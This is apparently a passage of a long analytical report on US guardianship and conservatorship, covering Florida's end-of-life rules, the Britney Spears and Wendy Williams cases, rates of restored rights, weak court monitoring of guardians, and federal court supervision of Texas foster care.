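Public guardians soon reported that the approval rule was hurting dying wards. They said that some doctors would not sign forms or appear in court, and that some courts missed the deadlines. Meanwhile, staff resuscitated wards, causing injuries and needless pain. Public guardians had an interest in a lighter rule, but one would expect these harms when a dying person has to wait for a hearing.

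The legislature replaced the rule in 2023. Under the Florida Senate's *Guardianship power regarding life-prolonging procedures* (2024), a professional guardian must ask the court before signing a do-not-resuscitate order or withholding life-prolonging treatment. That treatment includes artificial feeding, so the rule also covers decisions like capping Stryker's tube. The guardian must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the ward would have made the same decision. The guardian can rely on the ward's best interests only if there is no indication of what the ward would have wanted. The ward, the ward's lawyer and the next of kin normally receive notice, and the court must hold a hearing if the ward objects. In an emergency, the court must hold a preliminary hearing within 72 hours and, if it needs more evidence, a full hearing within four more days.

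There are two exceptions:

- A guardian whom the court has authorized to carry out the ward's advance directive can withhold treatment in line with it, provided there are no known objections.
- A guardian with authority over health care can sign a do-not-resuscitate order for a ward in hospital if two doctors document that recovery is not reasonably likely, death is imminent and resuscitation would cause harm or more pain. The guardian must first notify the known next of kin. The order cannot go against the ward's expressed wishes or any known objection, and the guardian has two business days to report it to the court.

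Fierle could not lawfully have used the hospital exception for Stryker, who objected and whose condition was not generally terminal. She would have needed a hearing, at which Pandya could have testified. The rule gives less protection to a ward who cannot speak and has no lawyer, because the court depends on the guardian to report the ward's past wishes and name relatives who might object. In 2018, AdventHealth told the court that it did not know where Stryker's daughter was.

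## Why is a guardianship hard to end?

The Norths needed two years and their daughter's determination to get out of April Parks's guardianship. Guardianship generally lasts for the rest of a person's life, according to *Restorative Justice* (2025), a brief from the National Center on Elder Abuse. This is often reasonable, since dementia rarely improves. But the singer Britney Spears spent almost 14 years under a conservatorship in California, even though she could plainly do a great deal for herself.

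In January 2008, doctors twice held Britney Spears for psychiatric evaluation against her will. Her father, James Spears, petitioned for a conservatorship. In February, Judge Reva Goetz gave him control over her daily life and, with a co-conservator, her money. Within a year she had released a number one album and was preparing for almost 100 shows. Much of what is known about the following years comes from confidential court records that The New York Times obtained and reported on in 2021.

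### A lawyer she had not chosen

The judge, Goetz, found Spears incapable of hiring a lawyer and appointed Samuel Ingham III to represent her. Another lawyer, Jon Eardley, said he was acting for Spears to win back control of her estate, but Goetz had already found that she could not hire one, according to ABA Journal's *Britney Spears Legal Bills Top $2.7M Under Dad's Conservatorship*. The finding made the conservatorship harder to end because Spears needed a lawyer to argue that she could run her own affairs, and only the court could choose one.

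Ingham, Britney Spears's lawyer, charged $475 an hour and earned nearly $3 million from the case, according to Jordan News' *Britney Spears courtroom plea spurs questions for her lawyer*. His fees would stop if the conservatorship ended, though nobody has shown that this influenced him. His usually short meetings with her seem more important. In 2014, six years into the case, he told the court that a recent 90-minute meeting was at least three times as long as any before it, which means no earlier meeting had lasted more than half an hour.

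Ingham did pass on her complaints at that hearing, including her wish to end the conservatorship. In 2020 he told the court that she was afraid of her father and asked it to suspend him. But he never filed a petition to end the conservatorship.

### Paying for both sides

Spears's estate paid both Ingham and her father's lawyers, who argued against what she wanted. In one bill, her father's lawyers charged $890,000 for about four months of work, including media strategy for defending the conservatorship. Few relatives would serve as conservators if they had to defend every decision at their own expense. But this arrangement means that a ward pays more when her side fights harder, as in Florida's fee disputes.

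James Spears also stood to lose a lot of money if the conservatorship ended. He received about $16,000 a month, plus $2,000 for office rent. The court approved a 2.95 percent commission for his work on his daughter's 2011 tour and 1.5 percent of the gross revenue from her Las Vegas residency. The residency reportedly earned $138 million, so his share would have been about $2 million. Unlike Parks, who had to create work to bill for it, he earned more when his daughter worked more. In 2014, Ingham told the court that Britney Spears had thought about retiring but believed the conservatorship ruled it out.

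### What she knew about her rights

Spears told the court in June 2021, "I didn't know I could petition the conservatorship to end it", according to the transcript in KTTZ's *Read Britney Spears' Statement To The Court In Her Conservatorship Hearing* (2021). Earlier that year, one of her father's lawyers had said she could ask her own lawyer to file a petition at any time, but had never done so in 13 years.

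Both may be right. Spears had asked for the conservatorship to end at least twice, through Ingham in 2014 and in an interview with a court investigator in 2016. She may not have known that a judge would normally need a formal petition before ruling on it. DW's *Britney Spears asks judge to end her conservatorship* reports that when Spears asked again in 2021, Judge Brenda Penny, who had taken over from Goetz, said she could not act without a petition. Kim Stryker had the same trouble in Florida, where she emailed a complaint about her father's care but did not start a case. Most people would learn about the right form from their lawyer, and could ask another lawyer if theirs didn't mention it.

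At the 2014 hearing, Judge Goetz suggested, perhaps not seriously, leaving Spears with a false belief. Ingham said his client thought she could not marry. Goetz did not recall any order about marriage but told him "you may not want to tell her that". Ingham replied that the subject had somehow not come up. Seven years later, Spears was still telling the court that she was not allowed to marry.

### Proving capacity again

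Goetz said in 2014 that she would consider ending the conservatorship, but did not guarantee it, if Spears established a healthy relationship with a therapist and produced a year of clean drug tests. A judge worried about a relapse could reasonably want both, but many people who have no therapist or who take drugs keep the right to run their own lives. Those at the hearing also suggested that Spears's boyfriend might be provoking her discontent, which made her objection look like a symptom of undue influence.

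In 2021, Spears asked the court to release her without another evaluation. She said her father had told her that she failed a previous one and would have to enter a facility, which cost her $60,000 a month. If this is accurate, she had good reason to avoid another evaluation, but refusing one makes a person look as if they expect to fail it.

### Success as a reason to continue

A court filing in Spears's name stated that the conservatorship had "rescued her from a collapse, exploitation by predatory individuals and financial ruin" (Michigan Public, 2021). Her career seemed to support this, but Spears saw her work as evidence against the conservatorship, arguing that nobody who could work and pay other people should be in one.

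Neither argument is conclusive. Someone who is doing well under a guardianship may still need it, and a woman who can perform for two hours may be unable to spot a swindler. A court could test whether she still needs a guardian by returning some powers and watching what happens. Spears said she had an allowance of $2,000 a week and could not restain her kitchen cabinets, so a court could have started by giving her more control over her spending and her home.

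In 2016, the court investigator's report called for "a pathway to independence" but concluded that the conservatorship should continue because of her complex finances, her susceptibility to undue influence and "intermittent" drug issues. It was still in place five years later. A person can do nothing to end a conservatorship if the court treats her good years as evidence that it works and her bad years as evidence that she needs it.

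### The conservators' case and the end

On June 23, 2021, Spears spoke to the court for 24 minutes. She said that her management had forced her to tour in 2018, that a therapist had put her on lithium against her wishes, and that her team would not let a doctor remove her contraceptive device so she could try for a baby. LBC's *Britney Spears' conservatorship statement in full* (2021) has a transcript. The court ended the conservatorship without ruling on these allegations.

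The conservators also had a serious case. Spears was in crisis in 2008, and a rich and famous person in crisis is an easy target. By 2021, she had nearly $60 million. The investigator who recommended continuing the conservatorship in 2016 worked for the court, not the family. A lawyer for Tri Star, her former business manager, stressed that the court had approved the arrangement for more than 12 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britney Spears’ lawyer* (2022). But those approvals are weaker evidence than they seem, because Spears had no lawyer of her own choosing to contest them. The conservatorship may well have protected her in 2008, but it is much less clear that she still needed it once she was touring the world.

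A week after Britney Spears testified, Judge Penny refused to remove her father, James Spears, from the conservatorship. Penny was ruling on a request from the previous November, not responding to the testimony, according to Snopes' *Judge Denies Request To Remove Father from Britney Spears’ Conservatorship* (2021). The Los Angeles Times' *Britney Spears’ court-appointed attorney resigns* (2021) reported that her attorney, Ingham, filed to resign on July 6. A petition then asked the court to appoint another guardian to help Spears look for a lawyer, according to Baer's *Here's The Official Transcript Of Britney Spears' Explosive Conservatorship Hearing*.

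In mid-July, Penny let Spears hire Mathew Rosengart, a former federal prosecutor. Penny suspended James Spears in late September and ended the conservatorship on November 12 without requiring a new evaluation.

Britney Spears's conservatorship lasted more than 13 years and ended four months after she got a lawyer she had chosen, Mathew Rosengart. Rosengart may not deserve all the credit, since her testimony and a popular documentary had also put the court under intense public scrutiny, and her father asked to end the conservatorship in September 2021.

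### How often do courts restore rights?

Few wards have a fortune or a fan movement, so we can learn little about their chances from Spears's release. The best evidence is *Restoration of Rights in Adult Guardianship Research & Recommendations*, a 2017 study by the American Bar Association's Commission on Law and Aging and Virginia Tech, which collected the first data on restoration from several states. It found only 275 terminations in four states over three years, or about 23 per state per year, according to *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018).

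Courts in Illinois, Kentucky, Minnesota and Washington restored all financial rights nearly 70 percent of the time between August 2012 and August 2015, according to Financial Advisor's *Adults Under Guardianship Should Have Chance To Regain Rights, ABA Says*. The figure covers only cases that reached a court, so it excludes wards who never found a lawyer or never learned that they could ask for their rights back.

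Nobody knows what share of all wards regain their rights. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) surveyed state court administrators for *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* and found that most states cannot even readily count their guardianships. It would also help to know how many wards have recovered or never needed a guardian. Twenty-three restorations a year might be about right if nearly all wards have advanced dementia, but it is far too few if many are young adults with mild disabilities.

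Some people remain under guardianship after the reason for it has passed. Wood and Pogach describe a woman in her mid-thirties in Washington, DC, who could not consent to life-saving treatment during a medical crisis, so a court appointed a relative as her guardian to consent for her. She survived and wanted to leave her nursing home, but the guardian would not help her plan a move. She regained her rights with the help of a lawyer from a disability rights organization.

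The guardian's attitude strongly affects whether a guardianship ends. The National Guardianship Association's standards require a guardian to seek to end or narrow the order in several situations, including when the ward wants to challenge it. A conservator who followed this standard would have gone to court for Spears in 2014. Some guardians petition for restoration, while others oppose it, either to protect the ward or to protect their own income.

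The standard of proof can also work against the ward. In eight of the states that the ABA study classified, the person who wants to end a guardianship must provide clear and convincing evidence. If the evidence about a woman's capacity is evenly balanced, a court that applies this standard could not put her under guardianship, but it also could not release her if she were already a ward. Seven states require only proof that restoration is more likely than not to be justified. Two follow a model law under which the ward makes an initial case and the opponent must then prove that she still needs a guardian. The model law seems fairest because it treats a doubtful case the same way whether the court is imposing a guardianship or ending one.

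### Wendy Williams

The case of Wendy Williams, a former television host in New York, shows that a ward can have a lawyer and a lot of publicity and still be unable to end a guardianship. Wells Fargo froze her accounts in 2022 and asked for a guardianship because it believed someone was exploiting her financially, according to AllHipHop's *Wendy Williams' Dad Dead At 94 As She Battles For Her Freedom*. Doctors diagnosed her with frontotemporal dementia, a progressive brain disease, in 2023. Because the guardianship began before the diagnosis that people now cite to justify it, disproving the diagnosis might not be enough to end it.

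The medical evidence conflicts. A neurologist hired by Williams's lawyers reportedly found no evidence of the disease in late 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Where Is Wendy Williams Now?*. But OK!'s *Wendy Williams Makes Rare Outing Amid Guardianship Drama and Health Woes* (2026) cites a TMZ report that another evaluation that year had confirmed it. Both accounts are second-hand. If she has the disease, she will probably get worse and a guardian may be protecting her, but otherwise she has spent years under guardianship because of a mistake.

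On November 24, 2026, Williams was still under guardianship. Her lawyer, Joe Tacopina, said her guardian, Sabrina Morrissey, had refused to let her spend Thanksgiving with her family in Miami, and that a court conference due on November 6 had been cancelled with no new date, according to That Grape Juice's *Wendy Williams BLOCKED From Thanksgiving Family Visit as Guardianship Battle Intensifies* (2026). Morrissey had not responded publicly. Tacopina also says Williams had been led to expect to be free by Christmas 2025.

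New York's Mental Hygiene Law puts the burden of proof on whoever objects to ending a guardianship, which gives Williams a legal advantage that most wards lack. But this does little for her until a judge holds a hearing and rules.

### Lawyers, supporters and expiry dates

California changed its law partly in response to the Spears case. Assembly Bill 1194, from 2021, lets a conservatee choose her own lawyer even if her capacity is in doubt, and requires the lawyer to argue for what she wants. This would have helped Spears in 2008. Assembly Bill 1663, from 2022, makes courts consider alternatives before appointing a conservator. It also lets a judge end a conservatorship without a full evidentiary hearing if the conservator and conservatee both want that, but the law does less for someone whose conservator is fighting her.

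Nevada has guaranteed every ward a lawyer since 2017, but in 2018 Wood and Pogach counted only 12 states that guaranteed an appointed lawyer to someone trying to end a guardianship. Only a handful of states have laws that protect a person's rights after a guardian takes over, according to AARP's *Adult Guardianship*.

Reforms are mixed too. Kansas now requires lawyers in adult cases to argue for the person's wishes, but Utah weakened the right to counsel for people with intellectual disabilities in 2025, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026). Under an Alaska bill, people who cannot afford a lawyer would no longer get one automatically, but only if they asked, an official visitor recommended it or the judge thought it necessary.

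Maine already has a similar rule, and 75 percent of the people facing guardianship there in 2019–21 had no appointed lawyer. Among those with developmental disabilities, 90 percent had no lawyer. People with a lawyer were significantly less likely to end up under a full guardianship. Some of this difference may arise because people who can ask for a lawyer probably have more capacity. These figures also concern new guardianships, so a lawyer's effect on ending an existing one could be larger or smaller.

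In supported decision-making, an alternative to guardianship, a person keeps the right to decide and chooses people to help her understand her options. Her sister might go through a lease with her and explain what happens if she misses the rent, but the person herself decides whether to sign. The coalition counts 39 states that formally recognize such agreements. Courts have also used them to end guardianships. In Indiana, 27-year-old Jamie Beck regained her rights after showing that she could manage with support. A supporter can still pressure or mislead someone, but the person can dismiss a supporter, which a ward cannot do with a guardian. Successes like Beck's don't show how often these arrangements work or how often supporters abuse them.

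Courts can also set an end date for a guardianship. In 2013, a Virginia judge replaced Jenny Hatch's parents as her guardians with two friends and ordered the guardianship to end after a year, which it did. To continue after an order expires, the guardian has to go back to court and show that the ward still needs a guardian. Spears's conservatorship had periodic reviews, but it continued unless someone persuaded the judge to stop it. Japan is also reforming its open-ended guardianships.

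Expiry dates would burden courts and families. The parents of a man with a severe lifelong disability, for example, would have to prove the same facts every few years. How well an expiry date protects someone also depends on the quality of the hearing at the end. In the Norths' case, the court replaced their emergency order with a permanent one.

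## What do courts know about the guardians they appoint?

Florida judges could look up how many of Rebecca Fierle's roughly 450 wards were in their own county, but OPPAGA notes that they had no statewide figure for any guardian. The number of wards nationwide is only an estimate.

### Where the 1.3 million comes from

In 1987 the Associated Press estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 elderly Americans were under guardianship, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse. In 2011 Uekert and Van Duizend of the National Center for State Courts, a research nonprofit, estimated in *Adult Guardianships* that the number for adults of all ages was 1.5 million. Only three states and the District of Columbia could tell them how many guardianships were active. The last column of the table applies each place's rate to the whole country.

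| Place, 2008 | Active cases | Per 100,000 adults | US total at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vermont | 6,783 | 1,440 | 3.3 million |
| Arkansas | 29,985 | 1,408 | 3.2 million |
| Ohio | 38,857 | 453 | 1.0 million |
| District of Columbia | 1,714 | 362 | 0.8 million |
| All four together | 77,339 | 664 | 1.5 million |

Ohio has nearly three-quarters of the adults in this sample, so its rate largely determines the estimate. Giving the four places equal weight would have produced an estimate of about 2.1 million. Uekert and Van Duizend acknowledged that relying on four places was "less than ideal" and that the true number could be anywhere from under 1 million to over 3 million.

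Vermont's rate was four times the District of Columbia's, which may have more to do with record-keeping than with guardianship. Vermont had about 12 active cases for every new one that year, while the District had about four. Guardianships may last three times as long in Vermont, or its courts may have kept counting cases after the ward had died.

The 1.3 million figure dates from 2016 and also comes from the National Center for State Courts. Business Insider attributes it to Uekert, along with an estimate that courts oversee at least $50 billion in adult conservatorships. The newer figure is lower than the 2011 estimate even though it includes conservatorships, which the 2011 estimate left out, so the drop is not evidence that guardianship has become less common. Teaster and colleagues, who reviewed guardianship abuse for the National Institute of Justice in 2023, call 1.3 million the best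 estimate but describe its basis only as "varying reports by selected states". The National Center for State Courts' *Limitations of "official" statistics* says "We do not know" how many guardianship cases there are.

### Why courts lose count

In most lawsuits the court's work ends with the judgment, but in a guardianship the court's supervision starts with the judge's order. Court statistics often don't reflect this. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Scan of the Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data Landscape*, interviewed 25 people in early 2022, most of them state court staff. In one state, courts mark a case "closed" as soon as the judge appoints a guardian, because the state rates judges on how quickly they dispose of cases. Another state would call the same case "open" and use "active" for a petition the judge has not yet decided. Adding up such figures across states produces a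 meaningless total.

Other cases stay open long after they should have ended. One interviewee said that over five years officials had found 5,000 wards who were dead, and that many had been dead for years without anyone telling the court. If a court doesn't know whether a ward is alive, it is unlikely to know how her guardian treats her.

Courts also hold a lot of information that they cannot search. A petition may state the ward's age, for example, but if the court stores petitions as scanned documents, somebody has to open every file to find out how old the wards are.

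Later in 2022 Teaster and colleagues sent a survey to more than 200 people who knew about guardianship data. Only 34 answered any of the questions, and they came from 20 states. Respondents from at least 14 states said their courts could readily count the guardianships under review. This seems to be progress, since a Senate committee had found in 2018 that very few states could. But officials with good data were probably more willing to answer, and the survey has no data from the other 30 states.

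None of the state experts could say how much confirmed abuse there was. One said the best available method would be to count the guardians that judges had removed, but judges also replace guardians who fall ill.

### Twenty cases of proven abuse

In 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, collected hundreds of allegations of abuse by guardians from 45 states and the District of Columbia, but could not determine whether such abuse was widespread. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) examined 20 cases in detail, in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 wards.

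These numbers cannot show how common abuse is. GAO chose only cases that had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability, and it favoured those with professional guardians, several victims or large losses. A rate would require the number of abused wards and the total number of wards, and GAO could not find any organization that tracked either. The average loss of about $34,000 per victim is also misleading, because about half the victims were clients of one Alaska agency, whose officers mismanaged or stole an estimated $454,000, or less than $6,000 per client.

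In 12 of the 20 cases GAO examined, courts failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. Poor oversight probably leads to abuse, but we can't conclude that from these cases, because GAO did not examine how courts treated honest guardians. If courts fail to oversee 60 percent of all guardians, about 12 of any 20 cases would involve such a failure, whether or not oversight prevents abuse.

The cases are more useful for showing how oversight fails. A Colorado conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years, and the court's examiners told the family they lacked both the time and the knowledge to deal with the case. In California, two employees of a county public guardian's office stole from 20 wards. The office was several years behind on some of its annual accountings, and a court official told the prosecutor that the court lacked the staff to review accountings or even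 track all its cases. Nobody audited the accounts of the office's hundreds of other wards, so there may have been more victims.

Sometimes one agency knew about a problem and did not tell another. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended payments to a North Carolina guardian who had failed to file accountings two years in a row. It resumed them once he sent the paperwork, but never told the local court. He took $332,730 from his ward over 14 years. GAO found poor communication between courts and federal agencies in 11 of the 20 cases.

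GAO also tested how states certify guardians. Its investigators invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car and one with a dead person's Social Security number. They used these identities to obtain certification in New York and North Carolina and to meet the requirements in Illinois and Nevada. Nobody checked the applicants' credit or noticed the dead person's number.

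GAO picked these four states from the 13 with certification programs because they required neither fingerprint checks nor lengthy training, so stricter states would probably do better. The investigators also obtained only certificates, and a judge would still have had to appoint the applicants. But judges don't always catch what a certification program misses. In 6 of the 20 real cases, courts had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious financial problems.

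Six years later the extent of abuse was still unknown. Investigators for GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) spoke to court officials in six states, and none could provide reliable figures. The federal health department was about to launch a national reporting system that it said could help identify cases involving a guardian. In 2023 Teaster and colleagues wrote that the system could not yet capture data on abuse by guardians.

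### Who reads the reports?

In late 2020 the National Center for State Courts asked guardians, judges and others what happens to the reports that guardians file. The results, published in *Adult Guardianship Monitoring* (Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton, 2021), cover 542 completed surveys from 46 states and the District of Columbia. The survey went out through professional networks and reached few family guardians, so it isn't representative, and the researchers suspect that the results look better than the reality.

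Seventy-nine percent of respondents said that their court requires annual accountings. Only 5 percent said that nobody in particular reviews them, but 16 percent didn't know who does. Several commented that the reviews are cursory, and one said that the court did nothing even after someone pointed out obvious billing irregularities. Thirty-nine percent said that nobody but the guardian visits wards after the appointment.

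Judges and court administrators described a more active court than guardians did. For example, 63 percent of judges and administrators said a court investigator reviews reports on the ward's condition, compared with 30 percent of guardians and guardianship program managers. Guardians may not see work done inside the court, especially if their reports never cause concern. But judges may also be describing how their court is supposed to work.

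Technology has made missing reports easier to spot. In the previous survey, from 2005, a third of respondents said their court used computers to identify late filings. By 2020, 42 percent of all respondents said so, including 81 percent of judges and administrators. But a court that spots a late report may still do nothing about it. One respondent said their court lets guardians file late repeatedly, most likely because it would struggle to replace them.

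The courts' records also have large gaps. Only 53 percent of judges and administrators said their court's data include the ward's date of death, which may help explain how 5,000 dead wards could go unnoticed. Only 42 percent said the data cover the ward's assets, and about a quarter said the data cover complaints. Money is part of the problem, since 45 percent said their court had clearly too little funding for monitoring or none.

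### Florida's unfinished database

In 2022 Florida's legislature ordered a statewide database that would let judges see all of a guardian's cases. OPPAGA, the legislature's research office, reported in October 2025 on how well it worked.

The database held 6,478 active cases with a professional guardian on July 1, 2025. It had none from six counties, including Okaloosa, whose clerk's office had investigated Fierle. OPPAGA could trace only 3,649 cases, or 56 percent, to a particular guardian. In many of the others, the court had recorded the name of the bondholder, which may be a firm with several guardians under one bond. Clerks could solve this by entering in each case the registration number that Florida already gives every professional guardian, but all 67 county clerks would first have to change their systems.

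Most of the 345 guardians whom OPPAGA could identify had ten wards or fewer. But 25 guardians had more than 30 cases each, including one with 275, and together they served 40 percent of the wards in the matched cases.

Visiting 275 wards every quarter, as Florida requires, takes 1,100 visits a year, or more than four every working day. This may be possible, since staff can share the visits and several wards may live in the same facility. The National Guardianship Association recommends monthly visits, which would take 3,300 a year, or about 13 every working day.

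A large caseload is an easily checked warning sign of neglect, though not proof of it, and a judge should know about it before giving a guardian another ward. New Hampshire treats professional guardians as available only if they have fewer than 35 clients. In Ohio, guardians with ten or more wards get extra court oversight.

In 35 percent of active cases, the database did not show whether the guardian had filed the required reports. The reports may well be in the county's own files, but a judge in another county considering the same guardian can't see whether they were filed on time.

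A wrong entry in the database could do more harm than a missing one. One clerk knew that a guardian who worked under a shared bond had not met the reporting requirements, but the database showed that the guardian had. The database also listed a disciplinary history for only 11 of the 566 guardians with active registrations. That count is probably too low because the state regulator's website, the source of the data, left out some disciplinary actions.

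Few judges could have noticed such errors. Of the four OPPAGA interviewed, one used the database, two were waiting for access, and one had not known it existed.

Even a perfect list of professional guardians would cover only a minority of cases. Florida's clerks had 37,830 open guardianship cases in August 2025, probably an undercount, and professional guardians handled roughly one in six. Relatives presumably serve most of the other wards. Some of the officials Teaster and colleagues interviewed said family guardians accounted for most of the potential fraud cases their states had investigated.

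### California's one-person regulator

A state can also have a licensing agency check professional guardians. California designed its Professional Fiduciaries Bureau two decades ago, after a newspaper investigation showed that judges were not preventing abuse. In April 2026 the news organization CalMatters reported that the bureau had one employee and nearly 900 licensees. Its other three positions, including chief, were vacant, although its parent department provides some support.

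The bureau received 174 complaints in 2025. It took 58 days on average to issue a citation that year, but more than two years from the complaint to revoke or suspend a license. It has revoked five licenses since 2022. Most fiduciaries may be honest, but the bureau has only one employee, so it is poorly placed to check.

Donna Bogdanovich managed a trust for a man who goes by Vinyasi. In about 2018 someone warned the bureau that she was moving money between clients' accounts. The bureau closed the complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. Vinyasi complained in June 2019 that she had not paid his rent, and the bureau took no action against her at the time. Over the years it fined her several times for other violations and put her on probation, but she kept taking clients' money. Her scheme unravelled only after a victim went to the Los Angeles police in 2022.

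A court suspended Bogdanovich's license within weeks of her arrest, but this did not remove her from any of her cases. According to the bureau's records, she was still managing 24 cases and $2.8 million while in jail. She controlled Vinyasi's finances until she resigned, almost ten months after the arrest. She pleaded no contest to taking more than $160,000 from him and over $1 million from other clients.

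California's courts and the state bureau that licenses fiduciaries still don't share enough information. A 2021 law would require courts to notify the bureau when judges punish a fiduciary for abusing a license, but it takes effect only if the legislature funds it, which has not happened. One judge approved a settlement in which a family promised not to report a conservator to the bureau, although the bureau's rules forbid fiduciaries from making such deals.

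### Audits, alerts and bank data

Staff at the National Center for State Courts named Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Nevada as leaders in overseeing guardians, and OPPAGA interviewed officials from each.

| State | Main check | Start | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota | Financial experts review conservators' accounts, which arrive online | Audits in 2012, online accounts in 2015 | $315,000 in grants for two reporting portals, plus some state money |
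| Pennsylvania | Guardians report online, and software alerts court staff to late reports and possible problems | 2018 | $4.9 million to set up, $1.6 million a year to run |
| Nevada | A portal connects directly to the ward's bank and credit card accounts | Pilot due in October 2025 | $219,730 by August 2025 |

OPPAGA describes what these systems do and what they cost, but gives no figures for thefts caught, money recovered or false alarms. Officials reported that Pennsylvania can now more easily count its guardians and the wards each one has, partly because guardians report cases missing from their accounts. Officials also reported that Nevada, while cleaning up its records, found many cases in which courts had lost contact with both the guardian and the ward.

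The earlier cases suggest what each system might catch. Minnesota's auditors could have noticed April Parks's Christmas deliveries if the same people had reviewed many of her accounts. Pennsylvania's software produces an alert when a ward's main residence changes, so Fierle's repeated moves of Steven Stryker might have prompted someone to ask why no placement worked. Nevada's bank connection would make false accountings harder to file, because court staff could see what the guardian had spent.

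None of these checks would reliably expose a guardian like Mrs. Hale's, who pays an aide for help that her care home already provides. The bank data would match his invoices. Nevada also plans to compare recent spending with earlier spending, but an overcharge that starts in the first month would look normal. AdventHealth paid Fierle directly rather than through her wards' accounts, so bank data from those accounts would not have shown the payments either.

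A court also has to act on what its auditors find. An official in one state with an advanced system told Teaster and colleagues that judges had approved accounts the auditors had flagged. The judges may have had good explanations for the flagged items. But the auditors can only make recommendations and don't learn what the judge decides, so the state can't tell whether its auditors raise too many false alarms or its judges ignore real ones.

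## Did federal courts make state foster care safer?

A state that permanently takes a child from her parents effectively becomes her guardian. Texas calls this status permanent managing conservatorship, though it covers all of the child's care, not just her money. According to the advocacy group Children's Rights, caseworkers have at most 18 months to return a child to her parents or find her an adoptive family before she enters this status. The state then decides where she lives and whether to believe her if she reports that a foster father hit her.

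In 2011 the group sued Texas on behalf of about 12,000 of these children. Fifteen years later, the state investigates abuse reports much faster and most of its caseworkers have manageable caseloads. It is much harder to tell whether fewer children are abused.

### How a court comes to supervise an agency

In a class action, a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. A child needs an adult, called a next friend, to sue for her. In *M.D. v. Abbott*, the children claimed a constitutional right to be "reasonably safe from harm while in government custody", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Verdict of the Court*. Such a claim is difficult to win because officials must have been not just careless but so indifferent to the danger that it shocks the conscience. In its appeal, the Texas Attorney General (2018) called this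 standard "exceptionally high".

Children who win get an injunction, a court order that tells officials what to do from then on. The judge can't read thousands of case files, so she appoints monitors to read them and report to her. If officials disobey the order, she can hold them in contempt and fine them until they comply. Supervision ends when the state persuades the judge that it has complied or that the original problem is gone.

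### The findings and the appeals

Judge Janis Jack ruled for the children in December 2015, a year after a two-week trial. She found that the agency placed children far from home and that the state did not enforce its licensing standards at residential facilities, according to The Texas Tribune's *How a 12-year-old federal lawsuit turned a judge into Texas’ foster care* (2023). In June 2014, nearly half of caseworkers were responsible for 21 or more children, according to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas. The Child Welfare League of America recommends no more than 12 to 15.

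One of the children, S.A., entered care at five and went through more than 45 placements and 28 caseworkers. A caseworker who has just met a child is unlikely to notice that something has changed.

In 2018 the appeals court agreed that overloaded caseworkers and poor oversight of facilities put children at serious risk, but it struck down parts of the injunction. Courthouse News reported that Jack had gone too far by capping caseloads at 17 children. Kilmer explains in a law review article that the cap went beyond what was "minimally required" to fix the constitutional violation. In 2019 the court upheld the requirement for round-the-clock supervision only in licensed placements (*M.D. v. Abbott*, Justia), which left out children in unlicensed placements, who may need supervision even more. In 2020 the court reversed Jack again because she had changed the injunction after being told not to.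 More than 60 separate orders survived.

### What the monitors measured

The monitors were Kevin Ryan, who had run New Jersey's child welfare department, and Deborah Fowler, who ran the nonprofit Texas Appleseed. Their first major report, in June 2020, was 363 pages long, according to The Texas Tribune (2020). Many of their later figures appear in *M. D. v. Abbott* (Jones, 2024), the appeals court's most recent ruling in the case. The caseload figure for 2023–24 comes from The Texas Tribune (2026).

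| Measure | Period | Number reviewed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse investigations completed on time | 2019 | Not given | 21% |
| Abuse investigations completed on time | 2021–22 | Over 1,500 | 73% |
| Abuse investigations completed on time | 2022–23 | Over 1,600 | 84% |
| Investigations whose conclusion the monitors accepted | 2021–22 | 954 | 95% |
| Conclusions the monitors accepted in one unit, where investigators had not confirmed abuse | January–April 2023, plus five earlier cases | 69 | 45% |
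| Caseloads within 14 to 17 children per worker | 2023–24 | Not given | Over 82% |

The rise from 21 to 84 percent in investigations completed on time is the best evidence that the court changed something. Jack had ordered the state to complete investigations within 30 days, and the monitors kept checking whether it did. The on-time figure includes late investigations if the investigator recorded a good reason for the delay, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The figure also doesn't measure whether investigations reached the right conclusion.

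The monitors had less success with placements. In April 2024 hundreds of foster children a month were still staying in hotels, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas held in contempt over child welfare failures* (2024). Texas did not have enough licensed homes and facilities for children with severe behavioral needs. Tighter oversight may have worsened the shortage by closing some of them, although closing a dangerous facility protects the children in it. Between September 2019 and August 2025, the state put 173 facilities and placement agencies under "heightened monitoring", with weekly unannounced visits, according to Texas DFPS's *Quarterly Report on Court Monitor Fees* (2025). Of the 105 that left the program, 69 left because their contract ended and 36 because they met the requirements.

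### A dispute about averages

Judge Jack held Texas in contempt in November 2019, fining it $50,000 a day for three days, and again in September 2020, according to The Texas Tribune's *Judge admonishes Texas foster care officials, saying they don't properly monitor facilities* (2023). In April 2024 she imposed a fine of $100,000 a day over the Health and Human Services Commission unit that investigated abuse in facilities for people with intellectual disabilities.

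A girl known as Child C was the subject of 12 abuse or neglect allegations in a year. A staff member allegedly tased her in bed, and someone once dropped her off at an emergency room with a broken jaw. The facility's staff never called the state hotline, although the law required it. Investigators sometimes chose not to see her in person, and sometimes made no arrangements for sign language. The facility closed in 2023.

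The monitors reviewed 69 of the unit's investigations that had ended without confirming abuse, and disagreed with the conclusion in 38, or 55 percent. Texas argued that the judge should look at the whole system, where the monitors had accepted 95 percent of conclusions. In October 2024 the appeals court agreed with Texas. Jones called the 69 cases "a drop in the bucket" and noted that they did not include 37 investigations in which the unit had confirmed abuse. If the monitors had accepted all 37, the rate of disagreement would have been 36 percent.

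The systemwide average is a reasonable test of whether Texas broke the order, which covered every investigation, but a poor test of whether a child like Child C was safe. Children with intellectual disabilities are among the least able to complain or to challenge an investigator's mistake, so a state could do well on average while failing the children who most depend on it. Leaving out the confirmed cases also makes sense if the aim is to measure how often investigators wrongly dismiss an allegation. Jack rejected the state's argument because she thought it implied that "those little kids don't matter".

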